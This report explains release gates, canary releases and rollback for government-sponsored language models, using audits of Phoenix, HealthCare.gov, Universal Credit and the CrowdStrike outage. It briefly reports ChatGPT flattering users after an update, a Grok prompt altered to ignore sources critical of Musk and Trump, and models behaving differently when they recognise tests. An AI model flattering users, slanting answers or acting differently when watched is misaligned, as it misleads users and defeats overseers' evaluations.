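# Release gates and rollback for government-sponsored language models

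## Release gates, staged deployment and rollback, and how they apply to a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer what a person types. A government-sponsored model is a language model, or a service running on one, that a public body funds, builds or offers to the public. Governments have begun to supply such models. Switzerland has Apertus, which is meant to serve the public interest, and Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Other states buy access to a company's model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and found that the details of these contracts are often secret.

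Whoever supplies a language model has to decide when it is ready, who gets it first and how to withdraw it if it goes wrong. Software engineers and project managers have long had terms for these decisions. Most of those terms also apply to language models, though imperfectly.

### The terms, in a small example

A *release gate* is a decision point that a new version of a product may pass only if it meets conditions set in advance. Suppose a town council's web team has rebuilt the page that takes payment for swimming lane bookings. Before anyone outside the office sees the new page, the council writes down that it must charge the right price in every test booking, issue a refund and work on an old phone. The head of leisure services then makes the *go/no-go decision*, which means reading the test results, deciding yes or no and signing the record.

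In a *staged deployment*, the council then opens the page to its own staff, later to customers of one pool, and finally to customers of all five, with a gate between steps. In a *canary release*, it would instead send a small share of visitors to the new page and compare their bookings with everyone else's.

*Rollback* means returning people to the earlier version that works. The software guide *Canary Release* describes the simplest case, in which the operator reroutes users to the old system. *Withdrawal* means ending access altogether, with or without a replacement such as the desk at the pool. A *withdrawal criterion* is a condition, fixed before launch, that requires the operator to roll back or withdraw the system. If the council's criterion is "any customer pays twice", the duty engineer switches back the night it happens, without needing a meeting to decide.

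*Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's rule of rolling back first and investigating afterwards. When engineers there rushed to patch a new version while people were using it, the patches sometimes missed the fault or made things worse. Hilton also recommends rolling back every few weeks when nothing is wrong, because rollback can become impossible without anyone noticing. If the new payment page stores bookings in a format that the old page cannot read, the council can no longer return to the old page. The council can avoid this by first releasing an intermediate version that adds no features but can handle the new format.

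Central governments already have written procedures for gates of this kind. In Britain, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) reviews large public projects at fixed points. NISTA's *Gate 4 Review*, which comes before a service goes live, says a project team should show test results that meet pre-defined criteria, identify who makes the go/no-go decisions, and have a tested rollback plan. The *Go/No Go Release Checklist* from MOSIP, an open-source project for national identity systems, is a simpler version. The architect, the security lead, the testers and others each enter a status on it before a release. Neither document contains a test for whether a chatbot's answers are right.

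### The layers of a release

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI release as a set of decisions about separate components. The same approach helps with rollback, since some parts of a language model can be rolled back in minutes and others can't be rolled back at all.

Developers first train a *base model*, which can only continue text. They then train it further, on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, to produce an *instruct model*, which responds to requests. Both models consist of *weights*, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The operator adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question. Many services add document retrieval, which looks up passages in a chosen collection and passes them to the model with the question. Output filters check an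 answer before the user sees it. The operator can run the whole system as a *hosted service* on its own or rented machines, publish the weights for anyone to download, or do both.

The times below are rough, and they assume an operator that has kept its earlier versions.

| Layer | The way back | How fast | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Return to an older model, or train again | About a day to switch; months to retrain | The developer |
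| Instruct model | Return to the previous version, or repeat the second stage of training | About a day to switch; days to weeks to retrain | The developer, or the company that hosts it |
| System prompt | Restore the earlier text | Minutes to hours | The operator of the service |
| Document retrieval | Correct or remove a document; restore an earlier copy of the collection | Minutes to hours | The operator, with the office that owns the documents |
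| Output filters | Restore the earlier rules | Minutes to hours | The operator, or the vendor for filters built into its product |
| Hosted service | Switch it off | Minutes | Whoever controls the machines |
| Published weights | Take down the download page; existing copies stay in use | Never complete | Nobody |

An incident in April 2025 illustrates the timing of changes at two of these layers. An update had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, then began a full rollback of the model on Monday, which took around 24 hours to complete without disrupting the service.

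The prompt is quick to restore, but it is just as quick to change, and a release gate that covers only new models does not check those changes. Such a gate would have missed two unauthorised changes to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's published instructions telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer told them that an employee had added it without asking anyone, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the company removed it at once. Three months later another change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions. xAI fixed it within a few hours and then promised extra checks on prompt changes, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

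Retraining is slow. Lu and colleagues list about 6 million chip-hours for training the largest Apertus model on 4,096 chips, which works out to about two months of continuous running. An operator with a faulty model therefore wants an older one to fall back on, but at a first launch there isn't one. The only quick remedy for a new national model is to withdraw it, unless the sponsor has arranged a substitute.

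Layers also depend on one another, so Hilton's warning about the booking format applies here. An operator that restores last month's model but keeps this month's prompt and documents is running a combination nobody has tested. To restore a tested combination, the operator needs a record of which versions ran together.

The largest difference is between hosting a model and publishing it for download. A host can monitor use, limit it, cut off a user, update safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that none of these controls work on copies people have downloaded. Before publishing, a developer can still widen access in stages, for instance by starting with researchers, an option that the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also describes.

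### Why a language model is harder to gate than a payment page

The council can make the same booking twice and expect the same charge, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently because it normally picks its words with some randomness. Even when a tester sets the randomness to zero, a hosted model may not give identical answers. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, attributes this partly to hardware and the way the host batches requests, neither of which the tester controls. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), such tiny differences compounded from one turn to the next.

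Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, all easy for people, and ran each question six times on 18 models. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all sixteen answers right only about 61 percent of the time. So failures cluster on particular questions, and a tester who repeats questions has a fair chance of finding them. The method transfers to a text service about council tax, but the 86 percent figure does not, because 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception and the team kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

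When a payment page breaks, the server sends an error code. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a set-up that can pause and reverse a release when the new version returns too many of these codes. But if a chatbot gives a widow the wrong deadline for a pension claim, the server still sends the code for success. To catch the error, staff who know the right deadline must spend time reading the answer, or a second model must judge it, and that model also makes mistakes.

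Release tests can also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write that the usual tests cover too little and over-represent difficult or hostile requests, and that models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently. They instead took real conversations with the previous model, cut them off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed markedly after release, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time, against 54 percent for a set of deliberately hard prompts. In one case, however, a fault turned out to be 21 times more common than forecast. A first national model has no earlier conversations to replay. Its developers could use public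 collections of chats instead, though these gave weaker forecasts in the study.

Even good test questions can miss problems if testers put them to the wrong system. Testers often query the model directly through its programming interface, while the public uses a web page that adds a prompt, a search function and filters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that an evaluator who queries the model directly cannot know whether the public service gives the same answers. Testing for a release gate should therefore cover the finished service, including every layer.

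The last difficulty is that models with the same error rate can pose very different risks. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions, many of them traps, to 21 open-weight models and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6 percent. Wang then used a formula from earthquake research to estimate how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. In the upper part of the scale, each extra point made errors about four and a half times rarer for DeepSeek and about thirteen times rarer for Ministral. The exact figures deserve some caution, since a simpler count of bad errors ranked the 21 models quite differently.

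Wang's scale measures how false an answer is, but a sponsor needs to know how much harm it could do. For a release gate, a *severe error* is an answer that could harm a user's finances, rights, health or safety, and the sponsor has to define the term before testing starts. A deadline that is wrong by one day is a small error on Wang's scale, but it can cause someone to lose an appeal. Rare errors matter too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a one-in-a-million fault comes up about once a day in a system that answers a million questions a day.

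### Three kinds of sponsorship, and who holds the off switch

In the first arrangement, the state funds a model and someone else, typically a university or research institute, trains and hosts it. The host controls whether the model stays online. A ministry can ask the host to withdraw the model or stop funding it, but it can order a withdrawal only if the funding agreement gives it that right.

A state can also build a model through a public body, which trains one from scratch or adapts an open-weight model and then runs it. That body can use every control in the table until it publishes the weights, but it needs staff to operate them, including at weekends. Lu and colleagues count models from state-funded institutes as government-built, which is sensible for studying national strategy but less helpful for identifying who can end access outside working hours.

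When a public body offers a service that runs on a company's model, it controls the prompt and the documents and can close its own website at any time, but the company controls the model. Lu and colleagues warn that a vendor may alter the model or suspend the service without notice. Paying for a dedicated copy of the model prevents unexpected version changes, but the large vendors still replace or retire versions within months to roughly a year. A department may therefore be unable to roll back to the version it tested, and every forced change of version is a new release that needs its own gate.

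### What is particular to a public sponsor

Companies also launch too early, under pressure from competitors, whereas a government's deadlines come from summits, budgets and elections. National models attract this pressure because politicians want more from them than usefulness. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, reports that in January 2026 the head of Serbia's e-government services announced one as an instrument of "state sovereignty". Under NISTA's procedure, a team with unresolved problems must compare cancelling, delaying and proceeding, and "political issues" are among the factors to weigh. This at least puts the minister's date on record, so a reviewer can see what was set aside to meet it.

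People also tend to trust automated answers more than they should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, finds growing evidence of this in AI-assisted work. A government crest seems unlikely to make users more sceptical, though the evidence concerns AI tools in general, not official ones. A sponsor should assume that some people will act on an answer without checking it.

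Whether users can go elsewhere depends on the product. A national chat model competes with commercial ones, and Lu and colleagues caution that people may not use it. A service that explains a person's tax bill or benefit claim has no competitor, because there is only one tax office. Its users cannot leave when it gets worse, so the operator cannot rely on a drop in traffic to detect the problem. Withdrawing the service also hurts them unless the telephone line and ordinary web pages remain available.

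Finally, the money is public. Spain set aside €1 billion over five years, from 2022, for a plan to promote its languages, Kayser-Bril notes, and officials must be able to justify such sums. For the largest British projects, the results of gate reviews go to the Treasury and to the accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending. This duty gives officials a reason to use gates, since auditors will look for a signed decision backed by test results, but it can also discourage them from rolling a model back. At Google, Hilton writes, nobody asks a team why it rolled back, provided the team describes the problem it saw. A minister who withdraws a model after a public launch will be asked in parliament why it was withdrawn and what it cost, and so has a strong reason to leave it running longer. Both questions are easier to answer if the department published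 a withdrawal criterion before the launch.

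## What auditors found in the Phoenix and HealthCare.gov launches

Canada introduced Phoenix, a payroll system for its federal employees, in 2016. The United States opened HealthCare.gov, a website for buying health insurance, in October 2013. Both launches failed badly, and national auditors later examined them in detail. Neither system involved a language model, but officials had tests, outside reviews and written procedures much like the gates that NISTA prescribes, and they launched anyway. By contrast, the British government stopped Universal Credit, a welfare reform that ran into similar trouble at about the same time, while few people depended on it.

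### Phoenix

Canada wanted to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, hired IBM to adapt PeopleSoft, a commercial product. The department also moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct mistakes.

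Phoenix's problems began with its budget. In spring 2012, IBM estimated that building and introducing the system would cost C$274 million, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves spending, had approved C$155 million. The three executives running the project worked with IBM to reduce the project's scope instead of asking for the other C$119 million. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, left others untested and assigned fewer people to the work.

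One postponed function was retroactive pay, which includes the extra money owed to employees who filled in for a superior. The executives planned to add the missing functions only after all 101 departments had switched to Phoenix. They never recalculated the expected savings, although the estimate was based on software that included those functions.

They also shortened the interval between the two waves of the launch from seven months to two. Thirty-four departments switched in February 2016 and the other 67 in April. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) found that the department took four months from the launch to recognise that it had a serious problem. A staged deployment only protects people if each stage lasts longer than it takes to notice a fault, and here the second wave went ahead before anyone in charge had understood the first.

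The department had listed 984 functions that pay advisers would need. The auditors checked 111 and found 30 missing at launch. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and nobody had tested them again. Nobody tested the system as a whole, and the pay advisers never completed their final round of testing.

The project had scheduled a pilot in which one department would try a live version of Phoenix while the old system continued to pay its employees. In June 2015 the executives cancelled it because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, the kind of faults a pilot is meant to expose, and because a later pilot would have delayed the launch.

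Two outside firms reviewed the project shortly before launch. The department hired S.i. Systems, but the Phoenix executives approved the interview questions and the list of people to interview, all of whom worked on the project. The firm concluded that Phoenix was ready, even though its report raised significant concerns about security and untested contingency plans. The Treasury Board's secretariat separately hired Gartner, a technology consultancy, which warned on 11 February 2016 that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner advised starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system alongside Phoenix to compare results. The executives launched Phoenix thirteen days later without considering this advice.

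In January, 14 other departments also reported significant concerns, including incomplete and unsuccessful testing. Project officials then told a meeting of more than 30 senior civil servants that they had resolved these problems or had procedures for dealing with them. At a briefing on 18 February, the executives told their own Deputy Minister, the civil servant at the head of the department, that everything was ready. They did not mention the serious problems they knew about, either in person or in their briefing papers. He had no other source, because every committee that might have informed him reported through the same three people. The department's internal audit team had intended to audit Phoenix four times and never did. Phoenix went live six days after the briefing, and the auditors found no record of a decision to launch it.

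By then pay processing under the old system was already failing. Many experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi, and by July 2015 each adviser there could handle only about 150 employees' files, down from an average of 184 before centralisation. The plan assumed 200, rising to 400 with Phoenix. The centre could handle about 69,000 of the 92,000 files it already held, and the launch would bring it another 92,000. Although the project had itself dismantled the old system as a fallback, officials at the January meeting cited the lack of money and advisers to keep it running as a reason to go ahead.

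The contingency plan did not replace that fallback. The department finished the plan less than two weeks before launch and did not test it. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem.

About 30 percent of employees had an error in their pay on 6 April 2016, when only the first wave was using Phoenix. A year later the figure was about 51 percent. By the end of June 2017, unresolved overpayments and underpayments totaled more than C$520 million. More than 150,000 employees served by the Miramichi centre had pay requests waiting to be processed, four times as many as before. CFRA (2017) reported that the government expected to spend C$540 million on repairs, and that the Auditor General said a lasting solution would cost more and take years. The C$540 million was more than four times the sum the executives had chosen not to request in 2012. In 2018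 the auditors judged Phoenix less efficient and more expensive than the 40-year-old system it replaced, and called the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required an online marketplace for health insurance in every American state. The federal government had to run one for states that did not set up their own, and 36 states used it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), was responsible for the federal marketplace.

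CMS planned to open HealthCare.gov on 1 October 2013 and treated the date as fixed. The law required only that insurance coverage begin by 1 January 2014. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) interviewed 86 people involved and found that some staff and contractors wrongly believed the October date was in the statute. Others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CMS leaders never formally discussed postponing, although the agency had previously opened the website for Medicare's drug benefit, Part D, three weeks late after missing several promised dates.

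The specification for HealthCare.gov kept changing. CMS did not learn how many states it would have to serve until around January 2013, and it was still settling rules on benefits and applications in February and June. In May it asked its main contractor, CGI Federal, for a simple tool that would let people create accounts early, by 1 July. A week after that deadline, officials counted 105 defects in the tool. One official later called this the "first inkling" of how bad things were.

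CMS's rules required an end-to-end test, in which testers take a simulated customer through all the connected systems to see whether they work together. The test never took place because the parts arrived too late. In September, independent reviewers counted 45 critical and 324 serious errors in the code of the main enrolment system and saw no sign that anyone was correcting them, according to GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2015). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress.) CMS guidance also recommended ten reviews before such a system went live, but the agency could show that it had held only five for the main enrolment system. GAO's earlier *Healthcare.gov* (2014) adds that CMS moved a readiness review from March to September and never obtained the approvals it needed.

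One gate did produce a signed decision. On 24 September the chief information security officer at CMS objected that the enrolment system had not had enough security testing. The CMS Administrator responded by signing a temporary authorisation that let the system run for six months while staff finished the tests. The signature identified who had accepted the risk, and Phoenix had no such record. But the gate did not delay the launch, because the Administrator let staff finish the required tests afterwards.

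The warnings about HealthCare.gov reached more senior people than the warnings about Phoenix did in Canada. CMS received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013, and some went to the Administrator. But the agency did not bring them together. One firm's 11 technical reports went only to technical staff, while the management consultancy McKinsey presented its findings only to senior officials. The project's technical chief did not know that McKinsey had reported. In the final summer, technical staff avoided passing on more bad news, largely because they still expected to succeed. When leaders asked for a live demonstration a month before launch, CGI Federal showed them pictures of the screens. Two later demonstrations worked, which must have reassured them.

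Like the Phoenix executives, CMS made late cuts to protect its launch date. It postponed a tool for comparing insurance plans because tests showed that the tool gave inaccurate information. QSSI, the contractor that built the login system, had mistakenly expected visitors to use the tool without creating an account, though the tool would have required one. Everyone had to go through the login system, which became the worst bottleneck on opening day. A full end-to-end test could have exposed QSSI's misunderstanding.

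On 1 October about 250,000 people tried to use HealthCare.gov at once, five times as many as officials had expected. Outages began within two hours, and six people managed to choose an insurance plan that day. The backup was a paper application, filled in with help from a call centre.

#### How CMS repaired it

Within three weeks HHS had put a new manager in charge, and the government had recruited engineers from technology firms. At first nobody could see the whole system, and one engineer recalled that the team often learned from CNN whether the site was working. CMS bought monitoring tools and replaced several scattered control rooms with one, where agency and contractor staff worked together. Policy specialists sat with the programmers and told them what the site was supposed to do. QSSI began coordinating all the contractors. Advisers had suggested such a role long before launch, and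 CMS had believed it was filling it itself. A board that had often cancelled its meetings before the launch now met daily to decide which changes mattered most.

The team chose to repair the existing code because starting again would have taken too long, but CMS also hired separate developers to build replacements for three key components. The site was working 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month. CMS gave people nine more days to sign up for coverage starting in January. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

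CMS prepared differently for the second year. It cut about half of the proposed new features at the start, and set a date after which programmers could change the code only to fix faults found in testing. In September 2014, two months before everyone else used it, CMS introduced a new application form to the small number of people allowed to enrol outside the main period. When a new login system was not ready, CMS adapted part of the old one and held the new one back until February. The second enrolment period had no system outages.

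This recovery is the best evidence in the audits that gates help, because the same agency ran the same service with much of the same staff. The comparison is imperfect because the second launch started from a working site and had far more political attention. The code was also still poor in July 2014, when reviewers found more than 11,000 critical violations of coding standards in one part of the system. The estimated value of the six main contracts had risen from $464 million to $824 million. CMS had agreed to pay CGI Federal's costs regardless of the outcome, so it also paid for hours spent correcting defects. It withheld about $267,000, or 2 percent, of the company's fees.

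### Universal Credit

Universal Credit merges six British benefits for working-age households into one payment. The Department for Work and Pensions planned to start taking new claims from out-of-work people across the country in October 2013. It estimated that if it settled the policy before building the computer systems, as it usually did, it could not launch until April 2015. The department could not explain to auditors how it had chosen the earlier date, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013).

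The programme's early history resembles that of Phoenix. Reviewers described a "fortress" mentality in the programme team and a habit of reporting only good news. In 2012 the department did not fully carry out two-thirds of the recommendations it received from internal auditors and the Major Projects Authority, a forerunner of NISTA. But the authority was outside the department, and in February 2013 it reported that the programme still had no detailed plan of how the new benefit would work. The government then had the authority's head lead a 13-week "reset", and the department abandoned the national launch.

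Only a small trial remained. By the end of July 2013, it covered four sites and had taken about 1,000 claims, against a forecast of 184,000 claimants by the following April. Everyone else stayed on the old benefits, which still had working systems and staff. Claimants on the new system could not report changes in their circumstances online as planned, so the decision to stop kept that fault, and any others, from affecting most of the country. But the trial accepted only the simplest claims, and staff had to complete some steps by hand, so it could not test how the system would handle difficult cases or large numbers of claims.

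Going slowly was expensive. The department wrote off £34 million of new software and equipment in 2013. It then extended the old trial system while building a replacement, which the National Audit Office judged in 2014 to be safer but significantly more costly. Scottish Housing News' *Damning report finds Universal Credit ‘may never deliver value for money’* reported that by 2018 each claim cost £699 a year to run, when the department had aimed for £173. The department had planned to finish in 2017 but was still moving people off the old benefits at the end of 2023. It then put the total cost of implementation at £2.9 billion, up from £2.4 billion in 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024). At a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee (2024), the chair put the increase at over £900 million, evidently using a different starting point.

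The delay may also have deprived the public of the reform's benefits. In 2012 the department forecast a net gain of £7 billion a year once Universal Credit was complete. If the true figure was even half that, the gain forgone in each year of delay was more than all the extra spending on implementation. However, the forecast came from the department promoting the reform, and by 2018 it admitted that it could not measure whether Universal Credit was moving the expected number of people into work.

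In 2018 the National Audit Office concluded that returning to the old benefits would be so complex and costly that the government had "no practical choice" but to continue with Universal Credit, as PoliticsHome's *Universal Credit ‘may cost more to run’ than old benefits system* reported.

### The failures that recur, and whether they apply to a language model

The auditors worked separately, in three countries, and reported many of the same faults.

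| Fault | Phoenix | HealthCare.gov | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule came before readiness | Executives cancelled the pilot to avoid a delay | Staff treated 1 October as a legal deadline, which it was not | The department could not explain its choice of October 2013 |
| No clear pass mark | Departments that helped with testing did not know what counted as a pass | All 14 test plans for the main enrolment system lacked detailed pass criteria | The department had no adequate measure of progress |
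| Reviews came too late or changed little | Gartner reported 13 days before launch | CMS moved a readiness review from March to September | The department left most of the 2012 recommendations unfinished |
| Warnings lost on the way up | Three executives controlled what the Deputy Minister heard | Technical staff and senior officials saw different reports | The team reported good news |
| Weak fallback | The plan assumed that Phoenix would keep running | Paper forms and a call centre | The old benefits continued, but in 2014 there was no plan in case the new digital service failed |

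The entry on Universal Credit's missing backup plan comes from ITPro's *Universal Credit backup plan "non-existent", warns watchdog*, which reported that a failure could have added £2.8 billion in staff costs.

The audits cannot establish how much each fault raised the risk of failure. Auditors investigate projects that went wrong, and other projects may have had the same faults and launched safely. The faults are also easier to see afterwards. CMS officials had seen tight deadlines and unfinished work before, and had repaired the Part D system after its launch, so their optimism had some basis. Several people who joined HealthCare.gov later thought the difficulty of the task had contributed to the failure as much as bad management.

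The faults with schedules and warnings could occur in any project, including one to build a language model. A minister who has promised a national model for a summit puts its developers in the same position as the CMS staff. The Auditor General of Canada recommended that the Treasury Board's secretariat commission independent reviews of every major go/no-go decision and send the conclusions directly to the responsible Deputy Minister. Such reviews would work equally well for a language model if the reviewers report early enough for someone to act.

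Chatbots need a fallback too, but one that answers questions about benefits usually starts with a better fallback than Phoenix had, because it runs alongside a telephone line and ordinary web pages. The department loses that advantage if it pays for the chatbot by dismissing the people who answer the telephone. It would be safer to leave those savings out of the budget until the chatbot has worked for some time. Phoenix also depended on a version of Oracle's PeopleSoft that the company expected to stop supporting in 2018, two years after launch, and the project had no plan to upgrade. A public service that runs on a company's model faces the same problem sooner, because vendors replace their models often.

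Pass marks are harder to transfer from payroll systems to chatbots. A specialist can work out each employee's correct pay from the contract, the hours and the pay rules. A tester can then demand zero errors in a set of trial payslips, and an auditor can later calculate that half the workforce had a mistake in its pay. A chatbot's answer about a carer's benefit may be accurate in every sentence but omit the condition that disqualifies the person asking, and two experienced advisers might disagree about whether that answer passes.

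Some questions have exact answers, such as rates, deadlines and age limits, and testers can count errors in these much as they would on a payslip. For the rest, the sponsor has to have specialists mark a sample of answers against its definition of a severe error. The result is an estimate, and small samples can mislead. If one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, testers who check 100 randomly chosen questions would find none about nine times in ten. With 3,000 questions, the chance of finding at least one rises to 95 percent, provided the specialists recognise every error.

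Gartner's advice to run the old and new systems side by side can also be applied to language models. Staff can keep answering the public while the model answers the same questions in drafts that only the testers see. A computer can compare payroll figures and list every difference, but someone has to read both written replies and decide whether the difference matters, so the comparison takes far more work and covers fewer cases.

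Errors after launch are harder to detect in a chatbot than they were in Phoenix. HealthCare.gov's failure was obvious because the site stopped working. Phoenix kept running but paid people the wrong amounts, a possibility its contingency plan barely covered. Its managers took four months to recognise the problem, even though underpaid employees can see the error on payday and have every reason to complain. Someone who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot may discover the error months later, or never, and may not connect the resulting loss with the answer. A chatbot's contingency plan therefore has to cover a service that appears to be working normally. It has to specify who reads a sample of answers each week and how many severe errors require the operator to withdraw the service.

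## Canary releases and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The cancelled Phoenix pilot would have tried the new payroll on one department while the old system went on paying its staff. A canary release similarly tries a new version on a small share of users first. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to detect gas. By July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, was releasing its program code in stages, but not one type of data file. On 19 July, a faulty file of that type crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

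### How a canary release works

The operator first chooses how much traffic to send to the new version. Google gives an example in which the new version fails on 20 percent of the requests it handles. If it handles only 5 percent of traffic, 1 percent of all requests fail instead of 20 percent, and most users notice nothing.

Both versions then run at the same time, and the people still using the old one serve as a control group. Google considers it risky to replace the old version completely and compare this week with last week, because usage changes over time. For example, a tax office that did this in the week of a filing deadline would be comparing hurried users with users who had more time.

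Before the release, the operator decides which measures to compare and how large a difference counts as a failure. Google suggests a dozen measures at most, ranked by how well they reveal problems that users would notice. For a web page, failed requests and slow replies are good measures. Processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting anyone, and engineers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the canary. The operator also needs separate figures for each version. In Google's example, the new version has an error rate of 20 percent, but the combined rate is only 1 percent, which could pass for background noise.

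The operator then widens the release or reverses it, and software can make this decision. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared Google system that analyses the measures during a change. Depending on the result, the release can go forward, roll back or wait for a person to review it. Operators can widen a release in stages, using a small first stage to check for obvious problems such as crashes and later stages with more users to detect subtler faults. Google strongly advises against running two canaries at once, because engineers may be unable to tell which change caused a problem.

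### What CrowdStrike released

CrowdStrike's Falcon product includes a sensor, a program that watches a customer's computer for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. This part loads early in start-up so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early.

CrowdStrike sends the sensor two kinds of update. New program code goes first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to all customers, who can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, consists of data files describing suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that an automatic checker validated these files before release, but they did not go through the stages used for code. Customers who had chosen to stay on older code had no similar control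 over the data files.

The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The test files all had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The feature passed its automated tests and a stress test. Four updates sent to customers in March and April also worked, and they used the same wildcard.

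On 19 July a new file specified an actual value for the 21st field. The automatic checker approved the file because it, too, was designed for a sensor that would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had trusted the file because of the March stress test, the automatic checker and the four earlier successful updates. Adam Meyers told a House subcommittee on the company's behalf that it had used its validation and testing processes for a decade (Meyers, 2024, *Testimony of Adam Meyers*). But none of the earlier updates had used the field that failed.

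The company released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was wide because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services.

A very small canary release would probably have caught this fault. Even if the file had crashed only 30 percent of the machines that received it, a test on nine typical machines would have had about a 96 percent chance of crashing at least one. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1 percent of its customers' machines and waited, about 85,000 computers would have crashed. But a crashed computer can't report its own failure, so the company would also have had to watch for machines that stopped reporting.

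CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because customers remain exposed to a new kind of attack until they receive the file that detects it. A sponsor of a language model will sometimes face the same pressure, for instance when a change to the system prompt would stop the model from giving dangerous advice. But a fault that affects a large share of users shows up in a few tests, so even an urgent change can go through a canary lasting a few minutes.

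CrowdStrike released its code in stages but treated its content files as routine, although a faulty file could also crash a computer. Changes to a chatbot's system prompt, documents and filters need the same caution as a new model, as the edits to Grok's prompt showed.

### Why replacing the file did not repair the computers

Computers that came online after 05:27 UTC were safe. Many of those that had already crashed kept restarting and crashing. CrowdStrike delivered corrections through the sensor, but the faulty file often crashed the machine before the sensor could download the replacement.

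CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) told customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired network so that it would connect sooner and might get the new file in time. If that failed, someone had to delete the faulty file by hand, which might first require a recovery key if the machine was encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker. For a rented server in a data centre, an engineer could detach the disk, connect it to a working server, delete the file and put the disk back.

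CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. More than 97 percent of sensors were back online by 24 July, and about 99 percent by 29 July, a level within normal weekly variation. The company had reversed the release in just over an hour, but the repairs took ten days.

CrowdStrike then corrected the number of fields, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it, and added tests that use a real value in every field. It now sends data files to successively larger groups of machines and waits after each step to check for problems. Customers can decide when and where to install the files. *One Year Later* (CrowdStrike, 2025) adds that customers can keep a particular version of the files, and that the sensor now detects repeated crashes and automatically puts the machine into a safe mode. The automatic safe mode directly addresses the repair of crashed machines,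 while staged releases only reduce the number that need repair.

A hosted chatbot is easier to restore than millions of crashed computers, but rolling back the model does not correct wrong answers it has already given. If a benefits chatbot gives the wrong appeal deadline for a day, people who wrote down that date may still rely on it after the rollback. The department has to find the affected conversations, work out who was harmed, contact those people and perhaps accept late appeals.

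To do this, the department needs a record of each answer and the version that produced it, and a way to reach the user. Many people would reasonably prefer to ask about benefits anonymously. A service that keeps no contact details can publish a correction and brief its telephone staff, but it can't be sure of reaching everyone. The sponsor has to choose between these risks before launch, because it can't recover records it never kept.

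### How many answers testers need to check

CrowdStrike's fault was obvious on any machine that had it. But a chatbot's severe errors may be rare, so testers need to know how many answers to check before they can expect to see one.

Suppose a fault appears in a proportion *p* of answers. The chance that one answer is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers are all free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

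1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

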